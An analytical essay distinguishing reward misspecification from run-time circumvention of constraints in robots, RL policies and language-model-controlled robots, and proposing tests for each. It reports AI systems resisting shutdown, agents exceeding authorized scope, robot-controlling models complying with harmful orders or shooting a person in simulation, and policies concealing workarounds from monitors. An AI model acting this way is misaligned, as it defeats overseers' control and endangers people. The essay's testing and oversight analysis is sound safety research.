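*Specification Gaming Examples*, a crowdsourced list of AI systems that met the letter of an objective but not its purpose, includes a story about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Someone who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to the Roomba and trained it with rewards for speed and penalties for hitting the bumper sensors. The network learned to drive backward, because the robot had no bumpers on the back. The story is anecdotal, since its only source is a tweet.

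Training can produce this behavior just by comparing total rewards, though it may look as if the robot was dodging its sensors. Suppose the robot earns 1 unit of reward per meter, loses 5 units each time its front bumpers register a hit, and runs into something every 10 meters whichever way it drives. Over 100 meters, it earns a net 50 units driving forward and 100 driving backward. Training therefore settles on driving backward, and the network doesn't need to represent the bumpers.

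*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), attributes such behavior to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. It uses "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. By this definition almost any failure is a misspecification, because a workaround is possible only where the designer has left a gap. A robot that circumvents a constraint is then also exploiting an incomplete one.

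Under misspecification, the training algorithm found the gap in the constraint by trying many behaviors and keeping those that scored well, whereas under circumvention, the trained policy looks for a way past the constraint while the robot is running. The Roomba's owner could have tested which was happening by moving the bumper to the back without retraining the network. If the network had only learned to drive backward, it would keep doing so and hit the bumper, but if it was driving backward to avoid the bumper, it would turn around, provided it could detect the change.

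### Five grades of evidence

| Grade | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full use | The policy uses all the cost or speed its constraint allows | An optimizer and a limit that restricts reward |
| 2. Unmeasured quantity | The policy earns more by increasing a load or danger that has no cost | An optimizer and an incomplete objective |
| 3. New gap after a fix | The designer closes a gap and trains again, and another unwanted behavior appears | The same, with another training run |
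| 4. Run-time circumvention | The running policy detects a constraint and finds a way around it that training did not teach | A representation of the constraint and a search for alternatives |
| 5. Concealment | The policy also hides the workaround from people or monitors | A representation of the observer as well |

Grades 1 to 3 require only an optimizer and an incomplete objective. The theorem about cost limits, for example, applies even to a policy that never observes its limit. A policy can find a new gap after a fix without remembering the old one, because training searches again under the revised objective. If the Roomba's owner had added a rear bumper and the retrained network had learned to scrape the robot's unprotected sides along the furniture, the cause would have been the same.

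Ordinary training can even teach a policy to tamper with its reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that could corrupt its own reward by staying in a certain region, as if holding down a button. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, but once a target happened to lie in that region, a standard algorithm called TD3 consistently learned to exploit it.

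The clearest examples of a fix followed by a new gap also come from simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how simulated hide-and-seek players learned to run away forever behind a movable wall. The researchers enclosed the play area and penalized leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to push ramps through the new walls at a corner so that the seekers couldn't use the ramps.

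Their second example is less clear. Dharna and colleagues say that agents in the video game StarCraft II first exploited the enemy's regenerating shields. After a fix, they say, the agents learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, says the second behavior appeared in the first experiments, which used a different reward, so the fix may not have caused it.

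Run-time circumvention is harder to establish, because training can also teach a policy to react to a constraint. In one simulation in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and "play dead" there. Mutation and selection were enough to produce this apparent concealment, because the test helped determine which organisms survived. The table's definition of run-time circumvention therefore excludes workarounds learned in training.

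### Where the physical robots fall

The next table places the physical cases from earlier sections on this scale. "None" means the case does not show a policy exploiting its constraint.

| Robot and study | What happened | Highest grade supported |
|---|---|---|
| Race car and Go1 (As and colleagues) | Met cost limits in simulation but exceeded them in reality | Full use, with model error |
| Crazyflie (Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues) | Commands were more abrupt when filter corrections had a low penalty | Probably full use |
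| Solo-12 (Chane-Sane and colleagues) | Exceeded the torque limit 0.5 to 1.7 percent of the time on average | Full use of a limit that training only discouraged breaking |
| OP3 (Haarnoja and colleagues) | Hard impacts broke knee gears | Unmeasured quantity |
| Go2 and A1 (Ségas, Qian, Wan and their colleagues) | Motors overheated during walking | Unmeasured quantity |
| Delivery robot and Crazyflie with a learned filter | Slightly crossed the filter's boundary without contact | None (model error and noise) |
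| Go2 (*LEAP-CBF*; Rober and colleagues) | Collided under some filters | None (wrong prediction or position estimate) |
| G1 (Yang and colleagues) | Avoided obstacles with its filter removed | None |
| Raibo (Kim and colleagues) | Stayed well below its limits outdoors | None |
| Go1 (Ma and colleagues) | Walked faster, with no measurements of hardware load | None |

The broken gears and hot motors are the most informative cases, because the designers added the missing quantity and retrained the policies. Both problems then became less severe, as we would expect if the objective had been incomplete.

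The researchers report no similar new problem from either fix, but they didn't look for one systematically. The only hint of one is that the heat-aware A1 stepped more quickly in simulation, which could wear out other parts of the leg.

### Physical cases from lists of specification gaming

Most entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* are games or simulations, and the list has no column for whether a robot was physical. One physical case is a Lego Mindstorms robot from 2004. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. The designer expected it to follow the track around a curve. Instead, it learned to alternate left and right turns, which moved it backward along a straight section where it was easy to stay on the track. The designer then added a reward for moving forward, because the original reward did not measure progress.

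The entry that sounds most like a robot defeating a restriction is about an arm that forced its gripper open by hitting a box. The researchers had deliberately disabled the gripper's own movement, but an outside force could still open it. An evolutionary search over many movements produced this behavior, so the arm needed no representation of the restriction. The list doesn't make clear whether the arm was physical or simulated.

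People retelling a story can also mistake a simulated robot for a physical one. In a well-known case from 2017, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping it. Dharna and colleagues cite it in their abstract as an example of AI bypassing human oversight on "physical manipulation tasks", but the clip in the article by Krakovna and colleagues shows a simulated hand.

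The evaluators rewarded what looked right from one angle, so the hand's policy needed no representation of a person who could be fooled, even though its behavior also looks like concealment. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. They could also have moved the camera without retraining the policy. If the hand had kept hovering in the old place, the policy would have learned only a position.

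The strongest physical example of an optimizer exploiting something its designers left out is a circuit, not a robot. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to generate a steady 25-kilohertz signal on a reconfigurable circuit board without capacitors. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring function sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some radio signals were stable for that long.

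Training on real hardware made this possible, since a simulator without the neighboring computers would have contained no signal for the policy to pick up. Most robot policies train in simulators instead, and the errors they exploit there often don't exist in reality. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports that in early experiments a behavior earned high reward in simulation but the physical robot could not reproduce it.

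News reports can also make an incomplete constraint sound like defiance. According to Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026), a DoorDash delivery robot drove through a police scene in June although officers warned it to turn back. DoorDash said the robot had stopped and waited safely, as the company had trained it to do. The most likely explanation is that its training did not cover spoken police orders, so it did not recognize the warnings as commands.

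### Why a fixed policy rarely finds a workaround while running

To get around a new constraint without retraining, a policy has to detect the constraint, predict what would happen if it acted differently, and choose among the alternatives. A typical control network applies the same calculation to each observation and does none of this explicitly.

The robot stuck behind a flat partition, for example, keeps pushing forward against its filter, whereas a controller searching for a way past the filter would try something else. Similarly, a policy that depends on its filter may push against it constantly without searching for a way past it.

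But a network with memory can learn a general method of trial and error. Suppose a robot trains in buildings where one of three doors is locked at random, and learns to try the next door when one doesn't open. If someone later locks a door to keep the robot away from people, it will try the other two out of habit, even though nobody trained it to get around that restriction.

A policy can also take information about its constraints as an input. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, for example, used the multipliers this way. A network with fixed weights can then respond to a constraint while it runs, though it learned how to respond during training.

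### Robots that plan as they move

At each step, a planning robot uses a model of the world to predict the results of many possible plans, then starts the one with the best predicted score. If an engineer adds a constraint to the model, the robot can find a different plan at the next step without retraining.

Suppose a delivery robot with a top speed of 2 meters per second can take a 20-meter corridor on the left or a 30-meter corridor on the right. The designer wants it to stay below 1 meter per second in both, but has installed a speed monitor only on the left. The monitor stops the robot for 60 seconds if it goes too fast. The planner compares three options:

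- the left corridor at 1 meter per second takes 20 seconds;
- the left corridor at 2 meters per second takes 10 seconds plus a 60-second stop;
- the right corridor at 2 meters per second takes 15 seconds.

The planner chooses the right-hand corridor and drives too fast, because its model represents the monitor only as a source of delay. If the designer had required every plan to stay below 1 meter per second, the left-hand corridor would take 20 seconds and the right-hand one 30, and the robot would drive slowly down the left. A planner is therefore safer when the designer writes the rule into the planning problem rather than only modeling the device that enforces it.

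This example meets the definition of run-time circumvention in a mechanical sense, though the planner optimizes only for a short trip. We want planners to do the same thing when a delivery cart blocks a corridor. The two cases differ in what the designer intended, which the planner's model may not include.

Planners can also exploit errors in their own models. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes planners that chose routes through the parts of the world their model predicted least accurately, which produced unrealistic plans. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that would all break a constraint, and its model has an independent 0.1 percent chance of wrongly classifying each one as safe. The chance that at least one is classified as safe is 63 percent. If that plan also has a higher predicted reward than the safe ones, the robot will attempt it. Cost critics create a similar problem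 during training, but errors in a planner's model can cause it every time the robot plans.

### Language models in control of robots

A language model can read a rule in its instructions, describe it and reason about other ways to complete a task. Its weights are fixed while the robot runs, but its input grows to include new instructions, camera images and its own earlier reasoning. It could therefore produce a workaround that nobody trained it to use.

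Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a small demonstration in which a language model controlling a physical robot sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its software agents had exceeded their authorized scope and attacked another company's systems.

The robot demonstration fits the definition of run-time circumvention, but it doesn't show why the model behaved this way. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* studied this question in software agents, using a task in which a shutdown would interrupt a series of math problems. Without advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied in 7 percent of 1,000 episodes. When it was instructed in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 percent. When the instructions also gave shutdown priority over the task, it complied in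 all 1,000.

The researchers counted any delay as noncompliance, even looking at a file before complying, so the remaining 16 percent is not a rate of sabotage. When they asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished its task, it again always complied. They conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a drive to survive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. In a third of the noncompliant episodes without a warning, the model also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

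One commenter objected that a clear instruction might outweigh the model's reasoning that shutdown interferes with its goals without removing it, so the reasoning could still lead to other unwanted actions that no instruction mentions. The researchers replied that the experiment offers evidence only of reasoning about one assigned task, not of a general tendency to resist shutdown.

Clear instructions also don't always work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The exact wording matters too, since Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than its own.

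These results are compatible with both ambiguity and circumvention. Ambiguous instructions can explain why a model puts its task ahead of a shutdown. If the model then looks for a way to prevent the shutdown, that is still circumvention at run time, whether or not it has any drive to survive. A designer can reduce the risk with better instructions, but an instruction that works in one setting may not work in another.

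Other tests show a simpler gap between what people want and what their restrictions cover. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave language models harmful instructions, first in text and then while they controlled a robot. The models refused 73 percent of the text requests, but between 18 and 25 percent when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot with two arms, six models that commanded hand positions refused in 18 percent of 612 trials, and three models that commanded joint angles refused in 41 percent of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused on the physical robot.

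These robots were obeying people, so the results are not evidence that robots circumvent their limits. The models had learned a restriction in text, but it did not reliably carry over to physical action. They sometimes missed the hazard and sometimes recognized it but acted anyway.

Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, found large differences between models in a simulated delivery task. Some shot people, including a protester who blocked the way, while others never did. In shooting the protester, the model removed an obstacle to its task without being retrained. But the obstacle was a person, not a constraint the designer had placed on the robot, and the instructions mentioned only the delivery.

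*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that a language model's output has an effect only when the surrounding program executes it, so conventional measures such as cutting a connection can stop even a model that tries to resist. For a robot, the equivalent is a switch that cuts power to the motors and that the model cannot control. The paper also warns that a system can manipulate the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it. People might then not realize that they should use the switch.

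### The case for incomplete constraints

Misspecification explains the trained robots' hot motors and broken gears with fewer assumptions than circumvention does. It requires only an optimizer and an objective that left out heat or impacts. For circumvention, we would also have to assume that the policy represented a constraint on heat or impacts and tried to get around it, although no such constraint existed.

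This explanation also predicts that adding the missing quantity will reduce the problem, as it did for heat and knee loads. It predicts that changing the training rule will change how much of its allowance a policy uses, as happened in Kim and colleagues' simulations. Neither result requires a change in what the policy represents about its constraints.

Misspecification explains the behavior of language models less well. An incomplete instruction can explain why a model gives its task too much priority, but not how it arrives at a particular workaround. If the model works out the workaround while the robot is running, the incomplete instruction makes the workaround possible, but the model's own search produces it.

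### What the record could have missed

The best argument on the other side is that hardly any physical test could have revealed circumvention. The studies in the table mostly measured speed, success, torque or temperature under a fixed set of constraints, so they had little chance of showing whether a policy could find a way around a new one. Suppose each of ten studies had a 5 percent chance of detecting this ability in a policy that had it. There would be a 60 percent chance that all ten missed it, so the lack of detections is only weak evidence that policies can't do this.

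Robots have also spent little time learning in the real world. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) counts only two robots that had learned to walk there with simple rewards, one of them in 20 minutes. The real-world runs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) lasted 28 to 45 minutes. At 50 steps per second, a 45-minute run collects 135,000 steps, fewer than the 4,096 simulated robots that Yang and colleagues used would collect in one simulated second. Such short runs give an optimizer few chances to find a rare physical loophole.

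Failures also tend to go unreported. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) notes that stories about algorithms subverting their designers' intentions rarely fit the standard scientific narrative, so researchers mostly share them with one another. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected eight years later, 16 were scientists' own accounts, documented for the first time. A robotics team that finds an odd behavior will probably fix it and publish the version that works.

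But informal reports can also exaggerate. The famous story about a neural network that learned to recognize the time of day instead of tanks probably never happened. Underreporting alone also doesn't favor circumvention, because most of the missing cases may be ordinary gaps in the constraints, like the Roomba's. For fixed policies, misspecification remains the better explanation until a test shows otherwise. For robots controlled by language models, there is too little evidence to estimate how often circumvention happens, but enough to justify testing for it before people rely on a stop command.

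### Changing a constraint without retraining

The most direct experiment is to change a constraint while keeping the policy's weights fixed. For example, suppose the robot with two corridors trained with the speed monitor always in the left corridor and therefore learned to drive fast in the right one.

| Monitor during the test | Policy with a fixed habit | Policy that searches while running |
|---|---|---|
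| Left, as in training | Right corridor, 15 seconds | Right corridor, 15 seconds |
| None | Right corridor, 15 seconds | Left corridor, 10 seconds |
| Right only | Right corridor, monitor stops it | Left corridor, 10 seconds |
| Both | Right corridor, monitor stops it | Left corridor at 1 meter per second, or a new workaround |

The robot must be able to detect the monitor, or it could not react even if it were capable of searching. Training must also have kept the monitor in one place. If the monitor had moved between episodes, the policy would have learned to look for it and choose the other corridor, as the digital organisms learned to recognize their test. The strongest evidence would be a kind of workaround that training never rewarded, such as a route through a third corridor that opens only during the test.

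A reaction to the monitor's appearance could also mislead researchers, so they should repeat the test with an inactive box that looks the same and, if the policy can receive such information, tell it which box works. The policy is responding to appearance if it avoids both boxes equally, and to what the monitor does if it avoids only the working one.

When a robot has a safety filter, researchers need to record the actions the policy proposes as well as the robot's motion. In the earlier wall example, loosening the filter doubled the robot's speed, although the policy had detected nothing and kept proposing the same action.

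A robot that doesn't find a workaround may still not be respecting its constraint. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, a Czech report on 300 trials with harmful instructions, describes robots that often attempted a task but were too clumsy to finish it. One system, MolmoAct2, completed only 6 of 100 trials, and because it can't answer in words, the researchers could not tell whether it was refusing or failing. Before concluding that a robot respects a constraint, researchers should therefore confirm that it can physically perform the workaround when asked.

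For language models, Google DeepMind's experiments are a good template. Researchers could give a physical robot a task and a stop command under three conditions: with ambiguous priorities, with a clear instruction that stopping comes first, and with the stop command arriving after the task is complete. If the robot resisted only when priorities were ambiguous, that would suggest the instructions were the cause. If it still resisted when priorities were clear, that would be much stronger evidence of circumvention, especially if the model found another workaround after researchers blocked the first.

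Such tests need many trials. If a robot obeys a stop command in all of 10 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 100 trials without a failure the upper bound is 3 percent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 percent. Physical trials are slow, so researchers could run most trials in simulation and use the real robot to check whether the failure rates match.

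Researchers could test for concealment by comparing a robot's behavior under a visible monitor with its behavior under a hidden one that measures the same thing. If the robot committed more violations when only the hidden monitor was active, that would show that it responds to observation. But if the visible monitor also imposed penalties during training, an ordinary policy could learn the same difference in behavior, so this test too needs a type of monitor that was absent from training.
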